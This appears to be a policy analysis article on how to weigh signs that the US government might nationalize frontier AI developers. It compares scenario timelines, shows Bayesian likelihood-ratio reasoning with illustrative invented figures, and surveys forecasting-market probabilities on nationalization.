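In the scenario, almost every government step follows a new model, a theft or a leak. If officials do respond to such events, the shorter timelines mean the later steps would also come sooner. But the group's newest scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, does not forecast those steps again. Lawfare describes it as a policy recommendation, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that it would delay superintelligence until 2040 and spread power across more companies and countries. A government that followed this advice would control training much more tightly than today but would not merge the developers.

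### Where the sequences agree, and what has happened out of order

Aschenbrenner and The Cairo Review describe similar sequences. In all three, officials begin by learning what the developers have, then tighten security or restrict access, and take formal ownership late, if at all. An alarming event speeds up the process.

The sources differ over how many developers remain. Aschenbrenner expects the laboratories to merge into one project, whereas most of the Cairo Review's stages leave several private companies in place. The sources also differ over when the government starts using compulsory law. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the government relies on contracts until November 2027, but the Cairo Review's sequence begins with the 2023 reporting duty under the Defense Production Act (DPA). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) gives no sequence because it starts at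 the extreme end of government control, with a single project that the government already directs.

| Step in the AI Futures Project's scenario | Date in the scenario | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China starts merging its companies' AI research | Mid-2026 | Chinese developers still compete with one another |
| The Pentagon buys more from the leading developer | Late 2026 | The Pentagon signed with Anthropic in July 2025 and excluded it in March 2026 |
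| The president receives a memo on nationalization | February 2027 | Trump said in an October interview that he would not nationalize the laboratories |
| Everyone working on the leading models needs a clearance | May 2027 | No general requirement |
| The White House plans to use the DPA to move data centres | August 2027 | The Pentagon threatened to use the Act for another purpose in February 2026 |
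| Officials and executives jointly oversee the leading developer | October 2027 | No government seat on a frontier developer's board |

Events have not followed the scenario's order. The Pentagon threatened compulsion 18 months before the fictional White House makes its plan. In June 2026, officials took two models off the market before finishing the tests for their voluntary review. Government shareholdings do not appear in the American half of the scenario but became one of the main proposals of 2026. Governments can also reverse steps, as President Trump did when he revoked the reporting duty.

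### The rule for weighing a sign

A sign's diagnostic value has a standard measure, the *likelihood ratio*. It is the chance of seeing the sign if a takeover is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if one is not. The rule for using it is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 5 percent chance is therefore odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053.

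The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone puts the chance that officials will be directing frontier AI research by the end of 2029 at 5 percent, which is odds of about 0.053. They then see a sign that would appear in 65 percent of futures with such a takeover and 50 percent of futures without one. The ratio of those percentages is 1.3, so the odds rise to 0.053 × 1.3, or about 0.068, which is a probability of about 6 percent. If the sign would instead appear in 60 percent of futures with a takeover and 10 percent of futures without one, the ratio is 6, and the odds rise to about 0.32, which is a probability of about 24 percent.

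### From weak signs to strong ones

The ratios in this table are invented too, and there are too few historical cases to measure them. The order is easier to defend than the figures. Each row starts from 5 percent, not from the result of the row above.

| Sign | Invented ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches and calls for a national project | 1.05 | 5.2% |
| A government stake without votes | 1.1 | 5.5% |
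| Voluntary review of models | 1.3 | 6% |
| Compulsory review before release | 1.5 | 7% |
| Special voting rights in a developer | 2.5 | 12% |
| Top-priority orders for AI chips | 3 | 14% |
| Government approval of training runs | 6 | 24% |
| Allocation of most chips to one project | 10 | 34% |
| A dedicated appropriation with a single director | 15 | 44% |
| Transfer of staff and model weights to a government site | 30 | 61% |

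Speeches are weak evidence because an official gives up nothing by making one. A non-voting stake in a developer takes some negotiation, but a government that only wanted a share of the profits would seek one too. Voluntary review deserves slightly more weight because officials learn how frontier models work, which they would need to know to direct research. But they would also want that knowledge if they were only worried about hackers.

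Compulsory review gives officials the power to refuse a release, but medicines and aircraft have gone through it for decades while their makers remained private. Special voting rights are harder to explain as regulation. A government can set release standards by law, so a veto inside the company suggests it wants a say in decisions those laws don't cover. Priority orders for chips come next because a regulator has no use for a large cluster, although the military might want one for its ordinary work.

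Requiring government approval for training runs would affect research directly. It is a weaker sign than control over chip allocation because a government might require approval to slow AI down, as in *Plan A*, and each company would still choose its own research. If officials sent most of the country's chips to one project, they would be choosing who could build a frontier model. A dedicated appropriation would add money that Congress had to defend, and a single director would supply the chain of command that the Genesis Mission lacks. Moving a developer's staff and model weights to a government site comes last, as the strongest sign, because an inspector would not need both. Moving only the model weights would be a weaker sign, since officials might just want to test or protect them.

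The strongest signs give the least warning. By the time researchers are moving to a government site, the takeover has more or less begun, while a speech might come years earlier and mean almost nothing. The signs in the middle of the table may therefore be the most useful to watch. The order would change if the outcome in question were state ownership of a company, with voting shares moving up and a government training cluster moving down.

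### Signs that point the other way

A sign with a ratio below 1 lowers the estimate. An invented ratio of 0.5 would lower an estimate of 5 percent to about 2.6 percent. A final court ruling that the DPA cannot make a developer train a model to the government's design might deserve a similar ratio, because it would close one of the few legal routes to directing research.

Court defeats are ambiguous evidence, though, because each follows an attempt by the government, and the attempt may raise the estimate before the defeat lowers it. Congress can also respond to a defeat by passing a law that grants the missing authority. Anthropic's August victory in California is weak evidence here, since the Pentagon was trying to stop using the company's products.

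Selling a stake can be similarly misleading. If the government sold its Intel shares at a profit, that would indicate little about its plans for AI, because Trump has treated the shares as an investment. It would be much better evidence of retreat if the government gave up a veto over a developer's releases or published review standards that a developer could enforce in court.

An agreement with China to limit frontier AI could make a government takeover of AI development either more or less likely. It would weaken the argument that America must race, but each government would need strict control over training to keep its promise. In June 2026, the public forecasting site Metaculus showed a 9 percent chance of such an agreement before 2029.

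### When two signs have one cause

It is tempting to multiply the ratios of every sign that appears. This is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that seeing one doesn't change the chance of seeing the other, either in futures with a takeover or in futures without one. Otherwise, the rule is:

ratio for A and B together = ratio for A × ratio for B once A has happened

Suppose the president decides to build one enormous cluster, and the Commerce Department allocates most AI chips to it and then gives top priority to orders for the remaining equipment. The priority orders add little evidence of a takeover, because officials who have allocated the chips will almost certainly issue them too. If they would do so in 95 percent of futures with a takeover and 90 percent of those without one, the ratio for the orders is only about 1.06. Combined with the invented ratio of 10 for the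 allocation, that raises an initial estimate of 5 percent to 36 percent, barely above the 34 percent from the allocation alone. Using the invented ratio of 3 for the orders instead would raise the estimate to 61 percent.

Several American measures of 2026 probably have a common cause of this kind. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying the political shift happened "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". If he is right, more capable models could largely explain the June order, the restriction on Anthropic, and OpenAI's delayed launch. Counting these as three independent signs would overstate the evidence.

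### Publicity, missing cases and skipped steps

Publicity is the easiest sign to count twice. Spencer Ackerman called for confiscation in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), which the news site Zeteo published on October 30, and he repeated the call on his own site three days later. Sam Altman's private talks about a 5 percent stake also led to a run of articles in July, and within a week the subject had reached Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). Treating ten such articles as independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.3, would raise an estimate from 5 percent to 42 percent, while treating them as one sign would raise it to only about 6 percent.

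Another mistake is to study only the industries that states took over. Suppose military contracts came before nine in ten takeovers, but eight in ten industries that stayed private had them too. The contracts would then be weak evidence of a coming takeover, because they would be only about 1.1 times as common in industries that were taken over as in those that stayed private.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney guarded against this mistake at a forecasting workshop described in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*. They gave six professional forecasters and five policy experts data on 35 American innovations, including many built by private companies. The government led 78 percent of the megaprojects but only 23 percent of the past AI developments, so the forecast depends heavily on which group AI is compared with. A tool that weighted all five groups of innovations equally gave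 a 59 percent chance of a government-led project, with a 90 percent range of 21 to 88 percent.

Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, though usually not by much, and their average ended at 34 percent. The data cover who built each technology but include no case in which a project moved from a private laboratory to a government one midway. They are therefore better evidence about whether governments start large projects than about whether they take over existing ones.

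The government need not finish one step before taking the next. Supporters of the gradual forecast expect officials to spend two to five years trying milder measures, which is a fair guess if concern rises slowly. But one workshop participant pointed out that a sudden disaster could lead straight to nationalization, and five thought that a breakthrough by a military rival would make the government more likely to use legal compulsion as a quick response. Another participant doubted that the government would be caught by surprise, because it probably knows a good deal about what the companies are building.

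The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models gives the first group some support, because it came without any public preparation. The government could also skip steps after a financial collapse. Under Schneier and Sanders' plan, it would acquire OpenAI and Anthropic after the markets had rejected them, without first needing compulsory review or chip allocation. The absence of the middle signs is therefore reassuring only when there is no crisis.

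### What forecasters expected, and of what

Several forecasting sites have questions directly about nationalization. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) opened on June 11, 2025, and also covers any AI "project". Kalshi, an exchange where people bet real money, has a similar contract that requires "operational control". Octagon AI, a market-analysis site, reported the contract's price in June 2026. Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024) covers "soft nationalization" of any frontier company and of particular ones such as xAI.

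The play-money site Manifold hosts several versions of the question. *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* accepts "ownership or control", while *Will the US government take control of Anthropic or its major technologies* requires "dominant" control. The page for *By what year will the first AI lab be nationalized* lists the other three Manifold forecasts in the table.

| Wording | Deadline | Date of forecast | Probability |
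|---|---|---|---|
| "control of any US AI company or project" (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | Autumn 2025 | 20% |
| The same question (Metaculus) | Before 2029 | June 2026 | 23% |
| "operational control of any private AI company or project" (Kalshi, from Octagon AI) | Before 2030 | June 2026 | 40% |
| "Any frontier AI company, 'soft nationalization'" (Metaculus) | Before 2030 | October 2025 | 75% |
| "ownership or control of a major artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory" (Manifold) | Before 2029 | September 2025 | 23% |
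| "take control of Anthropic or its major technologies" (Manifold) | Before 2030 | September 2024 | 22% |
| "Will a top US AI lab be nationalized" (Manifold) | By 2030 | January 2025 | 42% |
| "nationalized or have the Defense Production Act applied to it", about OpenAI (Manifold) | Mid-2030 | January 2025 | 31% |
| "Will the US or UK nationalize any frontier AI labs" (Manifold) | By 2035 | January 2025 | 44% |
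| "built and acquired via a USG-led project" (Anderson-Samways and Delaney) | By 2035, if the AI exists | 2025 | 34% |

The highest figure in the table, 75 percent, is for "soft nationalization", though only three people had made forecasts on that Metaculus question. In Manifold's *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, hard nationalization involves majority government ownership and also counts as soft nationalization. Under definitions like these, the soft version is always at least as likely as the hard one. Another Manifold question excludes relationships that merely resemble the one between the government and its military contractors, so the Boeing-like arrangement that Aschenbrenner considers possible might not count.

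The OpenAI question has the opposite problem, because a yes might provide almost no evidence about nationalization. The Pentagon routinely places priority orders under the DPA, and a single order for ordinary access to a model could arguably mean the Act had been "applied" to OpenAI.

The difference between Metaculus and Kalshi in June 2026 is harder to explain by wording, because "operational control" sounds at least as strict as "control". Kalshi's deadline is a year later, but if the monthly risk were constant, 23 percent by the end of 2028 would become only roughly 30 percent by the end of 2029. The remaining gap of about ten points may be due to thin trading. Only 419 contracts had changed hands, and in April the price fell by nine points and recovered two days later for no known reason. The Manifold figures are not very consistent either. The 44 percent forecast allows five more years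 and a second country but is only two points higher than the 42 percent one.

The workshop's 34 percent needs the most care. It is the chance that a government-led project would be first to build AI that speeds up AI research tenfold, provided someone in the United States develops such a system by the end of 2035. If the chance of that were, for illustration, 70 percent, the overall chance of a government-led project getting there first would be about 24 percent. A project counts as government-led only if the government decides when training starts and stops and acquires the finished model. Anderson-Samways and Delaney describe a case that would not count, in which a president receives daily reports on a training run and can halt it but never does, and the company keeps the model. Many people would still call that state control.

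The workshop's low forecast for nationalization leaves out a takeover after the project is finished. Two participants thought the government was more likely to act then, once it had seen an impressive model.

A forecast can serve as the prior odds in the rule above, but only for signs the forecasters had not already seen. Metaculus users in June 2026 knew about the Pentagon's February threat, so raising their 23 percent because of it would count the same evidence twice. A sign that appeared after June could still change the estimate. If its ratio were 1.3, a number invented for illustration, it would raise 23 percent to 28 percent.
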